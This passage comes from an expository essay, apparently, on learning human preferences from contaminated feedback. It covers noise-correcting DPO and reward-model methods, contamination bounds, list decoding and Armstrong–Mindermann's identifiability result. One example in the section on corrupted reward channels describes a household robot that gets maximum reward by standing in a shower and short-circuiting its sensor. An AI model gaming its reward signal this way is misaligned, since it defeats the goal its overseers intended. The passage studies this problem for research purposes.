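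In the example with 10% flips, the true gap between A and C is 2. If the developer ignores the flips and collects all three pairs equally often, the fitted gap is 1.47. It is closer to 1.42 if nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and closer to 1.55 if nearly all are between neighbours. With clean Bradley–Terry data, all three designs would give 2. (When every pair is equally common, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average vote share, as the Borda count does in elections.)

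Pukdee and colleagues also tested the effect of more data, using simulated preferences over 16 items. They altered one set of preferences so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit it, but kept the same best-fitting rewards. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted vote shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones. The learned rewards approached the same values in both cases, so a developer can't conclude that the model is right just because the rewards stabilize as the dataset grows.

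### Methods that correct for flips

Several recent methods try to learn from contaminated comparisons without clean examples. Most build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. To compute an answer's reward, DPO divides the trained model's probability of producing that answer by the original model's, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

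Xu and colleagues use a version of DPO. It can separate flips from preferences only because it assumes a logistic curve for each and allows the flip rate to depend on only a handful of features. They also require that none of these features duplicates the others.

The order of training matters too. Xu and colleagues train the language model for a while before using it to fit the flip rates, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. When they flipped 20% of the labels in a cleaned-up version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, accuracy was 98.6% with this warm-up and 85.0% without it. The method assumes that the general patterns are the intended preferences. If most annotators choose the longer answer out of laziness, that is also a general pattern, and the model will tend to learn it during the warm-up.

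Their model also allows flip rates above one half, in which case training reverses the recorded label. Xu and colleagues present this as a strength because the method can correct labels that are mostly wrong, but allowing such high rates also brings back an old ambiguity. If 70% of people choose the longer answer whenever the lengths differ greatly, the method could treat this as a preference for longer answers with few flips, or as a preference for shorter ones with many. It can distinguish between the two only by using patterns learned from other comparisons.

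On UltraFeedback, their small model was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% (70.8% against 67.2%). More errors should make learning harder, but the method may have recognised the simulated pattern of errors more easily when there were more examples of it. A larger model also showed the advantage. With 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 78.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best alternative.

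In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) base their method, Hölder-DPO, on different assumptions. They assume that the model can represent the clean preferences exactly and that, once it does, it will assign extremely low probability to flipped labels. They call the second assumption "tail contamination". During training, the method gives little weight to labels that are unlikely under the model. It then estimates what share of the data the model can account for and treats the rest as contamination.

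This assumption comes close to requiring that nearly every comparison be an anchor point. If 75% of people truly prefer A, a vote for B is not unlikely at all, whether or not it is a flip. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, give a formula for the resulting error in the general theory behind the method:

estimated contamination = true contamination × (1 − *ρ*/*C*).

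Here *C* is the average of *p^γ* over clean records, where *p* is the probability that the clean model assigns to a record and *γ* is a power that the developer chooses. *ρ* is the same average over contaminated records. If the clean model assigns zero probability to every contaminated record, *ρ* is zero and the estimate is exact.

Suppose the 70% vote arose because 75% of people truly prefer A and 10% of votes are flipped. With *γ* = 2, *C* is 0.4375 and *ρ* is 0.1875, so the estimated flip rate is 5.7%, even if the developer already knows the true preferences. If 99% truly preferred A, the estimate would be 9.9%. The method therefore works well when people nearly all agree, but otherwise counts some errors as real disagreement.

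The experiments with Hölder-DPO fit this pattern. In one, a program that rates the sentiment of film reviews supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped between 10 and 40% of the labels. The method's estimates of the flipped share were accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. With 40% flipped, the usual setting of *γ* = 2 gave an estimate of 24%, while other settings between 1 and 8 gave estimates from 25 to 44%. A developer who doesn't know the true rate has no obvious way to choose among these settings.

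The estimates were nearly perfect on the cleaned-up HH-RLHF data, at every flip rate. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in that dataset, so a model can easily tell them from the rejected ones, and a flipped label does look unlikely.

On Anthropic's original data, with no labels artificially flipped, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels were contaminated, well below the 39% flagged by the error-finding program in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. The two programs define an error differently, and neither result could be checked against ground truth. The Hölder-DPO researchers inspected the examples their method had removed and found many harmful requests for which both answers supplied the information. Some of these labels may not be mistakes, since an annotator who wanted a refusal had no good answer to choose.

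According to GPT-4's evaluations, removing the suspect labels improved the trained models. This is useful evidence for a developer who trusts GPT-4's evaluations. It doesn't show that the removed labels were errors, because removing sincere preferences that conflict with its evaluations could have the same effect.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes SelectiveRM, which uses labels for single answers instead of comparisons between answers. SelectiveRM matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that are hardest to match. The identifying assumption is that clean labels agree with the labels of similar answers more than noisy labels do. The paper acknowledges that systematic errors could break this assumption.

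The developer must also decide what share of the labels to keep. The best share in the experiments was about one minus the noise rate, so the method needs the noise rate, or a good estimate of it, as an input. If 70 of 100 people approve of an answer and the developer keeps 70% of the labels, the method will keep only the approvals and estimate that everyone approves.

When labels were flipped artificially, SelectiveRM reduced the average squared error on one safety dataset from 0.089 to 0.057, slightly better than the best alternative at 0.062. In real data, it is less clear that a label is wrong because it disagrees with the labels of similar cases. The paper's error-finding program flagged 48% of labels in SHP, another set of human preferences. Yet when Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from SHP, it predicted the preferred answer in a different dataset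 78% of the time. If 48% of the labels had been flipped at random, 10,000 comparisons would contain about as much information as 20 clean ones, so many of the flagged labels probably reflect something other than random error.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) also treats the flip rates as an input. It estimates how often a reward model wrongly accepts or rejects an answer, then corrects the rewards during training. This raised accuracy on maths problems by up to 6.7 percentage points. Maths suits the approach because researchers can measure the reward model's mistakes against correct answers.

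### A test with known flip rates

Most of these experiments measure whether the trained model improves, which can happen even if the estimated flip rate is wrong. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) tested the flip rate itself in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*. To learn which crystals experts find promising, they asked researchers to compare pairs of crystals by the flatness of their electronic bands (the energy levels available to electrons). Their model combines the Bradley–Terry formula with a single flip rate below one half.

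The method was tested on 2,714 comparisons labelled by a computed flatness score, with a known share of the labels reversed at random. A reward function was fitted to four fifths of the comparisons and the flip rate was estimated from the rest, with each fifth held out in turn. Estimating the flip rate from held-out comparisons matters because a flexible reward function can fit its own training labels almost perfectly, mistakes included, which makes the flip rate look too low. If the scale of the reward grew without limit, every minority vote would count as a flip, so a prior was used to prevent this.

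They ran the same test with approximate reward gaps. Their crystal generator is a diffusion model, which builds structures by gradually removing noise. A common shortcut estimates the model's reward gaps from its errors at a single step.

| Labels reversed | Estimate from exact reward gaps | Estimate from approximate gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
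| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

The exact gaps gave good estimates at the lower rates, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate in all three cases with reversed labels. The error at 20% is still large enough to matter, since a 70% vote would correspond to a true share of 83% with a flip rate of 20%, but 95% with a rate of 27.8%. The approximate gaps were much worse, adding about 20 percentage points to the estimate at every rate. They predicted the labels less well, and the model counted its prediction errors as labeling mistakes.

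This is good evidence that a fitted reward function can reveal randomly flipped labels. But the computed score gave every pair one correct label, so every flipped label was an error by construction. The test did not include people who choose differently because they have different tastes or because the options are closely matched, so it can't show whether the method would distinguish those choices from errors.

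Okabe and colleagues then applied the method to 3,504 votes by experts and estimated a flip rate of 5.0% (95% interval 0.8 to 9.2%). At that rate, a 70% vote would correspond to a true share of 72.2%, with a range of 70.3 to 74.5% across the interval. Using the approximate gaps instead would have given a flip rate of 20% and a true share of 83.3%.

The experts disagreed with the computed score in 21% of their votes, about four times the estimated flip rate. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts were applying a criterion that the score does not capture. A separate test showed that the experts agreed with one another more than independent errors and differences in difficulty could explain. This makes a shared criterion likely, but that criterion could include a shared mistake, which the estimated flip rate would not count.

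## Bounds when part of the feedback is arbitrary

Each method so far assumes something about how errors behave, such as that they occur at a constant rate or that annotators make them independently. A developer who believes none of these assumptions can instead assume only a limit on the amount of contamination. Let *e* now be the largest share of votes that may be contaminated. Contaminated votes could come from careless clicking, a shared bias or people paid to promote an answer, and some may match the annotator's true preference by chance.

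Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, 70 votes go to A, and 20 of the 100 votes are contaminated. The contamination may be unrelated to what people want, as when a software fault overwrites votes at random. The other 80 annotators are then representative of the whole group. If all the overwritten votes went to A, 50 of those 80 annotators prefer A, which is 62.5%. If they all went to B, 70 of the 80 prefer A, which is 87.5%.

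The general formula follows in the same way. If an unknown share *c* of the contaminated votes go to A, the recorded share is *q* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *ec*, so the true share is *p* = (*q* − *ec*)/(1 − *e*). Since *c* can be anything from 0 to 1,

(*q* − *e*)/(1 − *e*) ≤ *p* ≤ *q*/(1 − *e*),

cut off at 0 and 1. Less contamination gives a narrower range inside this one, so the bounds still hold if *e* is only an upper limit.

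Contamination may also depend on the truth. People who prefer B might be the ones who find the buttons confusing, for instance. The 20 annotators with contaminated votes are then no longer typical, and they could all prefer B although their votes went to A. In that case only 50 of the 100 prefer A. Or they could all prefer A although their votes went to B, which makes 90. So

*q* − *e* ≤ *p* ≤ *q* + *e*,

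again cut off at 0 and 1.

Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived both pairs of bounds in a working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), which they published in revised form as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). They proved that the bounds are tight, meaning that without further information no value between them can be ruled out. For the 70% vote, they give:

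| Largest contaminated share | True share for A if contamination is independent of the truth | True share for A if it may depend on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4 to 73.7% | 65 to 75% |
| 10% | 66.7 to 77.8% | 60 to 80% |
| 20% | 62.5 to 87.5% | 50 to 90% |
| 30% | 57.1 to 100% | 40 to 100% |
| 40% | 50 to 100% | 30 to 100% |

If the whole range lies above one half, we know that most people prefer A. This requires *e* to be below 2*q* − 1 if contamination is independent of the truth, and below *q* − ½ if it isn't. The limits are 40% and 20% for a 70% vote, but only 10% and 5% for a 55% vote.

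The strength of the preference can remain very uncertain even when its direction is clear. With 20% independent contamination, most people certainly prefer A, but under the Bradley–Terry model the reward difference could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.95. A reward model that has to weigh this preference against another would need a narrower range.

### Where the limit comes from

Without some limit on *e*, every vote might be contaminated, so the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Horowitz and Manski argue that statisticians who design estimators to withstand errors tacitly assume a limit too. They quote a textbook on robust statistics that puts gross errors at 1 to 10% of routine data. That range may be too low for human feedback, since the two estimates for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in the previous section were about 25% and 39%. With *e* at 25%, the true share behind a 70% vote could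 be anywhere from 45 to 95% if contamination may depend on the truth. But both estimates relied on the kind of assumption we have just dropped, so they can't establish the limit either.

The right limit also depends on what "intended" means. In an earlier example, 30 of the 70 people who chose A did so because of a false claim and would have switched to B after checking it. A developer who counted only slips might have set *e* at 20% and concluded that between 50 and 90% prefer A, when only 40% do on reflection. If the target is what people would want on reflection, *e* has to include every vote that reflection would change.

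The limit must also hold for the particular comparison. If a fifth of a dataset is contaminated, all the votes on A and B might be contaminated while most other comparisons are clean. Assigning annotators to comparisons at random helps if the contamination comes from certain people, but not if it comes from something in the answers, such as the false claim.

Horowitz and Manski applied their bounds to American household incomes for 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households, and it reported that 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. If the bureau's guesses could be wrong in any way, the true share was between 39.4% and 63.6%. If the households that answered were typical, it was between 44.8% and 58.6%. These ranges are wide for a fairly small amount of missing information.

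A similar limit appears when a system learns as it goes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that receives one comparison per round while an adversary flips at most *C* labels over *K* rounds. Its bound on the learner's total regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option, has one term that grows with the square root of *K* and another that grows in proportion to *C*. If *C* is fixed, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But if the adversary can flip a fixed share of the labels, *C* grows as fast as *K*, and the bound on the average loss stays above a positive constant.

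### When at most half the feedback is good

The bounds above allow any split of true preferences. If a comparison has one right answer, as the question about South Africa's president does, a limit on contamination can rule out more possibilities. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training a type of robot controller, has the developer estimate the largest share of preference labels that could be corrupted. It then keeps every candidate controller that disagrees with no more than that share of the labels.

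In our 70–30 vote, a limit of 20% would eliminate both answers, since neither has 80% of the votes. The developer would then know that the limit was too low or that the comparison has no single right answer. Any limit from 30% to just under 70% leaves only A, and a limit of 70% or more leaves both. Whatever the vote, a limit below 50% never leaves both answers, because two opposite answers can't each have more than half the votes. A limit of 50% leaves both if the vote is evenly split.

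When fewer than half the raters are reliable, we can't identify them by asking each rater about many answers and looking for people whose judgements fit together. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain why in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. Dishonest raters can copy the reliable ones with the items shuffled, so that they give to one answer the ratings that the reliable raters give to another. The copied ratings are as consistent as the originals, with the same amount of disagreement and the same pattern of small mistakes, so we can't tell from the data which group is reliable.

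This can happen without any malicious annotators. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators consistently favour confident answers and the other 30 consistently favour accurate ones. Both groups have complete and coherent preferences. If the developer assumes that more than half the annotators share the target preference, the target must be the preference of the 70. If the developer assumes only that at least a quarter do, the target could be either group's preference.

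Even when most of the feedback is good, the answer is usually only approximate. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers the average of a set of points, which we can think of as annotators' tastes measured along many dimensions. When more than half the points are good, the paper's method can estimate the average of the good population to within an error proportional to how widely the good points spread. This makes sense because bad points that sit among the good ones are hard to detect but can't move the average far.

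Knowing more about how good feedback varies can also help. In *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, Liu and Moitra (2021) assume that honest voters' rankings scatter around one central ranking according to the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the central one. A single strange ballot can badly distort the usual maximum likelihood estimate. Their estimator withstands large coalitions of dishonest voters, and its accuracy doesn't get worse as the number of options grows. But it relies on the Mallows model, which wouldn't fit honest voters divided into two camps.

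### Returning a list instead of an answer

When good feedback may be in the minority, a developer can accept a short list of candidates instead of a single answer. List-decodable learning algorithms return such a list and guarantee that at least one candidate is close to the truth. Maria-Florina Balcan and others introduced the idea in 2008, and Charikar and colleagues extended it to a wide range of problems in which most of the data may be bad.

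Let *α* be the share of feedback that is good. The list can be short because good feedback forms a group of at least that size, and there can be at most 1/*α* separate groups that large, or four if *α* is a quarter. Bad feedback does little harm if it resembles the good group, and ends up in a separate group if it differs a lot. With the 70 annotators who like confidence and the 30 who like accuracy, the list would have two entries.

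Short lists are rough, however. For points that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, earlier algorithms returned about 1/*α* candidates, the best of which could still miss the true average by around √log(1/*α*). No list of comparable length can do much better. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list can be as accurate as we like. To get within a distance *ε* of the truth, the list needs about

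exp(constant × log²(1/*α*)/*ε*²)

candidates. They also proved that no method can get by with substantially fewer. The number of dimensions doesn't matter, so a list for preferences with a thousand aspects need not be longer than one for preferences with ten.

High accuracy still requires many candidates. If *α* is 1/4 and the constant is 1, a value chosen purely for illustration, an error of half a standard deviation requires about 2,200 candidates, and an error of a quarter of a standard deviation requires about 20 trillion. The result also depends on the good data having exactly the assumed bell-shaped distribution. Annotators' tastes probably don't follow it, so for preferences the result is better evidence of what is possible in principle than of what a developer could do now.

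### Choosing from the list

A long list is less of a problem if the developer has some trusted feedback. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. The developer has a large amount of untrusted data, of which a share *α* is good, plus a few points known to come from the target distribution. Choosing among *m* candidates takes roughly log *m* trusted points, because each useful point can eliminate a large part of the list. In the illustration above, moving from 2,200 candidates to 20 trillion multiplies the number of trusted points needed by only about 16. A factor of four comes from the longer list, and another four from the need to tell closer candidates apart.

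Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, give an example in which the untrusted data establish that a set of statements must be either all true or all false. One trusted answer then settles every statement.

They also show how the one-half threshold changes when each annotator answers several questions. Suppose that good annotators make no mistakes, and that everyone answers *r* randomly chosen yes-or-no questions. A fixed number of trusted answers is enough to recover nearly all the right answers, however many questions there are, provided that

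*α* > 1/2ʳ.

If each annotator answers one question, good annotators must be in the majority. With two questions each, there are four possible patterns of answers. If exactly a quarter of annotators are good and give the right pattern, the others can split equally among the three wrong patterns, and the data will contain no information about which pattern is right. If more than a quarter are good, the right pattern must appear more than a quarter of the time. With ten questions each, there are 1,024 patterns, so the threshold falls to one good annotator in 1,024.

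If good annotators get a question wrong with probability *s*, the threshold rises to 1/(2 − 2*s*)ʳ. When *s* is 20% and each annotator answers ten questions, about one annotator in 110 must be good. The amount of untrusted data required is a much bigger obstacle. The method needs enough annotators to cover every possible set of *r* questions. With 1,000 questions, that means about a million annotators if each answers two, and about 10³⁰ if each answers ten.

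Steinhardt and colleagues need far less data per question but more good raters. In their setting, a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection and personally rates a few of them. Neither the manager nor any rater has to do more work as the collection grows, as long as there are about as many raters as items. A rater whose yes-or-no ratings match the manager's only 60% of the time still counts as reliable if the errors are independent.

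For a single comparison, trusted answers make the rest of the feedback almost unnecessary. A random sample of 100 trusted votes on A and B would give the true share to within about nine percentage points, whatever the other annotators did. The untrusted votes are useful because they link comparisons, so we can use a few trusted answers about some comparisons to learn about the rest.

Trusted votes can also tighten the bounds directly. Molinari describes work that extends Horowitz and Manski's bounds to partly verified data, with an application to school performance when some test scores may be invalid. In our example, suppose the developer confirms 60 of the 70 votes for A. Only the other ten votes for A can be wrong, so at least 60% of the annotators prefer A, even without any limit on *e*.

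### What 5% clean labels achieved

*CleanRM* (October 2026) tests the value of clean labels for reward models. It uses labels for single answers, such as "helpful" or "unhelpful", instead of comparisons. A network first estimates two flip rates for each answer, and the method uses them to estimate the true label from the recorded one. It then adjusts the flip rates until these estimates match the clean labels of similar answers as closely as possible. Finally, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss whose average equals what clean labels would have given, if the flip rates are right.

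The experiments used three public datasets. In each, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. They measured how much of the variation in clean test labels each reward model predicted. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
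|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

CleanRM did best on all three datasets. SelectiveRM, from the previous section, was the best method without clean labels. It almost matched the best rival that had them and beat several other methods that did, so clean labels helped little when a method used them badly. CleanRM's advantage also depends on the measure, since at least one rival had a lower average absolute error on each dataset.

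When CleanRM used one flip rate for all answers, its score on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10. This confirms that a constant rate is a bad assumption when the true rate varies, as it did here by design. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of more clean labels levelled off at about 3% of the data. With only 1% clean labels and a fifth of the other labels flipped, the score was still above 0.47. For a dataset the size of HelpSteer (about 37,000 labelled answers), 1% would be a few hundred labels.

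Better reward models also produced safer systems. The researchers used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and tested it on HarmBench, a set of requests designed to draw out harmful answers. Its safety score was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with the best competing method and 0.79 with CleanRM.

These are good results for so few clean labels. But the "clean" labels were the dataset's original labels, before the researchers flipped any, and for UltraFeedback those came from GPT-4's scores. If those scores are biased towards long answers, CleanRM would learn that bias and restore it wherever the added noise had hidden it. The experiments show that a few clean labels can help undo noise the researchers added, but they don't test whether the clean labels were free of bias.

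### Trusted labels when everyone shares the bias

*CleanRM* suggests getting clean labels from expert audits or by asking several people about the same answer. Asking several people doesn't remove mistakes they share. Audits work well for mistakes an expert can check, such as a wrong date, but less well for a bias that experts share.

Other methods assume a trusted source of data. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) compares many datasets of unknown quality with a small reference set and gives less weight to those that differ from it. It sets no limit on how many of the sources may be corrupt. But the reference set is whatever the learner has decided to trust. If a developer's own staff supply the reference labels and prefer confident answers, the method will give less weight to annotators who checked the facts. Steinhardt and colleagues make this dependence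 explicit by defining a reliable rater as one who broadly agrees with the manager.

Meister and Valiant's main example avoids the problem by using a different target, what students say they like. They imagine a company with survey data that don't record who is a student. The company can hire a few students to supply the trusted answers, and honest answers from them are enough for this target. If the target were what students would like after correcting some common mistake, hiring students would not be enough.

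The guarantee that one candidate on the list is good can also fail when all annotators share a bias, because it requires some share *α* of the feedback to come from the target preference. If all annotators prefer flattering answers and the developer wants to know what they would choose without the flattery, *α* may be zero where flattery affects the choice. The list can then describe every group of annotators accurately and still not contain the target preference.

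If the list does contain the target, trusted labels can help choose between two candidates as long as they are right more than half the time on the comparisons where the candidates disagree. Suppose one candidate rewards accuracy and the other rewards confidence, and the developer asks experts for 11 independent labels on comparisons where the confident answer is false. If the experts notice the falsehood 70% of the time, the majority of their labels will favor the right candidate about 92% of the time. If they notice it only 30% of the time, the majority will favor the wrong candidate about 92% of the time, and collecting more labels will make that error almost certain.

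It may therefore be easier to improve the conditions than to find unbiased people. A developer could give annotators more time, show them a reliable source, or rewrite both answers in the same tone. Ordinary annotators might then pass the 50% mark on the comparisons that matter. If 30 people switch from A to B after someone points out the false claim, the developer learns something that no number of ordinary votes would reveal. Treating the second set of answers as the trusted one still assumes that the correction revealed what those people wanted, and did not persuade them to want something else.

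## Systematic human error and the limits of observed choices

Trusted labels are hard to find when everyone shares a bias, so a developer might try to learn the bias itself. Enough observations of people's behaviour might reveal both what they want and how they go wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers a reward function from behaviour, but most of its methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we could learn without that assumption.

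They describe a person in two parts. A reward function *R* scores every action in every situation. A planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. The behaviour itself, π, is a complete list of what the person would do in each situation, so

*p*(*R*) = π.

The learner knows π exactly and wants to find *R*. Further observation is useless, because the learner can already predict everything the person will do.

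Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. They also prove a converse, that for any planner able to produce the behaviour, some reward function makes it do so. For instance, if we assume the person is perfectly rational, we can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. In Molinari's terms, perfect rationality is then a non-refutable assumption.

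If rewards depended only on the answers and not on the act of choosing, someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A could not be perfectly rational. But every reward function would still fit these choices, because a planner could produce the same choices whatever the reward function is.

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A. Each of the 70 might prefer A and choose well, or prefer B and choose badly, and the same goes for the 30 who chose B. Anything from 0 to 100% of them may prefer A. We got the same range at the start by letting the two labels flip at different rates, but here it stays that wide even if we know how every annotator would vote on every other comparison. (This is separate from the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known, such as the arbitrary zero of the reward scale.)

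Bayesian statistics doesn't solve this problem. To calculate how probable the behaviour is under a given reward function, we need to know how probable each planner is, and we can't learn that from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

### The cost of not knowing the reward

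*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about a problem closely related to how badly a system could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. In the paper, an agent observes a reward in each state it visits, but the observed reward may differ from the true one. For example, a household robot might get the maximum reward for standing in the shower because doing so short-circuits its sensor. Staying there may achieve nothing of value, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, it has no way of knowing that the cake reward isn't the corrupt one.

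The proof compares each possible world with its mirror image. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a state with true reward *r* in the first world has true reward 1 − *r* in the mirror world. The corruption also changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, and it therefore behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the first world, it earns *t* − *G* in the mirror world.

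Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any behaviour could earn in the first world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is *t* − *m*. The agent's regret is therefore

*M* − *G* in the first world, and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the mirror world.

These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of *M* − *m* or more, and *M* − *m* is the largest possible regret in that world. Therefore, if every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible.

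Suppose a system must give answer A or answer B each time, where one is worth 1 and the other 0. If it always gives A, it loses 1 every time if B is better. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.5 on average whichever answer is better, and it can't guarantee a smaller average loss however much corrupted feedback it gets.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to human behaviour, since a developer who knows nothing about the planner is in the same position as an agent that knows nothing about the corruption. But the bound describes the worst case, which includes the possibility that people hate everything they pursue, so it doesn't predict how badly a real system would do.

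### Judging a state from other states

Limiting the corruption does not by itself ensure that an agent performs well. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which an agent does almost as badly as possible, even though it treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. This happens because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state inflates its own reward, no other state provides evidence against it.

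Their remedy, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might observe 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can observe both rewards from each state. If it observes the same rewards, 0 and 1, from both states, those must be the true rewards, because any other explanation would require both states to be corrupt.

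More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that when at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, correct observations always outnumber wrong ones.

For human feedback, we could think of a state as the circumstances in which someone judges an answer. A user who has just been flattered may misjudge the flattering answer but might judge it better a week later, as might a stranger who reads the conversation. If the comparison has one right label, and at most two of five kinds of circumstances distort the judgement, the majority label across all five will be right.

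This works only if the distortion depends on the circumstances, so it can't remove a bias that annotators have in all circumstances. Everitt and colleagues consider their limit natural for faulty sensors, but think that human irrationality probably calls for different assumptions. Without such a limit, the impossibility result applies again, because the agent can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

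### Is the intended explanation the simplest?

A planner that ignores the reward function seems contrived, so we might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and consider three "degenerate" explanations of a person's behaviour:

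| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything |
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

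They prove that all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. Running the shortest program that encodes a planner and reward function fitting the behaviour produces that behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any row of the table. If the shortest program were a million bits long and the extra lines took 500, no degenerate explanation would need more than 1,000,500 bits.

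They also prove that simplicity can't settle whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Negating both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little to the length of the program. For example, someone who wants good advice and usually recognises it is redescribed as someone who wants bad advice and usually fails to recognise it.

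The last step of the argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is substantially more complex than the simplest one, so a learner that favoured simplicity would choose a degenerate explanation instead. They give three informal arguments for this.

Human biases are intricate. In a well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation would have to specify the size of every such effect. Judgements of rationality also depend on who makes them. People disagree about which choices are rational in some famous gambling puzzles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences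 from behaviour and have not found one.

These arguments make it likely that the reasonable explanation is complex, but the conjecture needs it to be more complex than the simplest explanation of the same behaviour, which is complex too. If people pursue something like a reward function through a biased planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both parts. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program. Even a slight difference could matter, because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. An explanation 20 bits longer would be about a million times less likely.

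The reasonable explanation has to separate biases from tastes. Paying more after seeing a high number is a bias, while paying more for better chocolate reflects a taste, but a record of what people do doesn't show which is which. Whether separating them takes a longer program depends on how brains produce behaviour, so the conjecture seems open. The negated explanation is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, because it is about as short as the original.

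Some critics think the argument would also count against using simplicity in physics. We could describe the universe as an empty initial state plus a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists trust simplicity to lead them to better laws. Physics differs, however, because physicists use their laws to predict experiments that nobody has done yet. Here the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so dividing that behaviour into a planner and a reward function predicts nothing further.

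Another objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the reasonable explanation is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and their proofs cover only languages in which a few basic operations, such as negation and finding a maximum, take little code. This restriction seems mild, because to design a language that favours the right explanation, we would already have to know which explanation is right.

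Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate explanations still do well if slow programs count as more complex, though for two of the three the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Considering only the simplicity of the reward function would favour the indifferent explanation, since a reward of zero is as simple as possible. In his introduction to an essay where Armstrong presents an earlier version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it suggestive, but not conclusive, for the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models.

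### Evidence from inside the person

People also talk about their preferences. Someone might say, "If I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching television." Speaking is also behaviour, so π already includes everything the person would say. To treat the remark as evidence about the planner, we have to assume that the speaker is sincere and knows what they want. These assumptions are reasonable, but the behaviour doesn't establish them.

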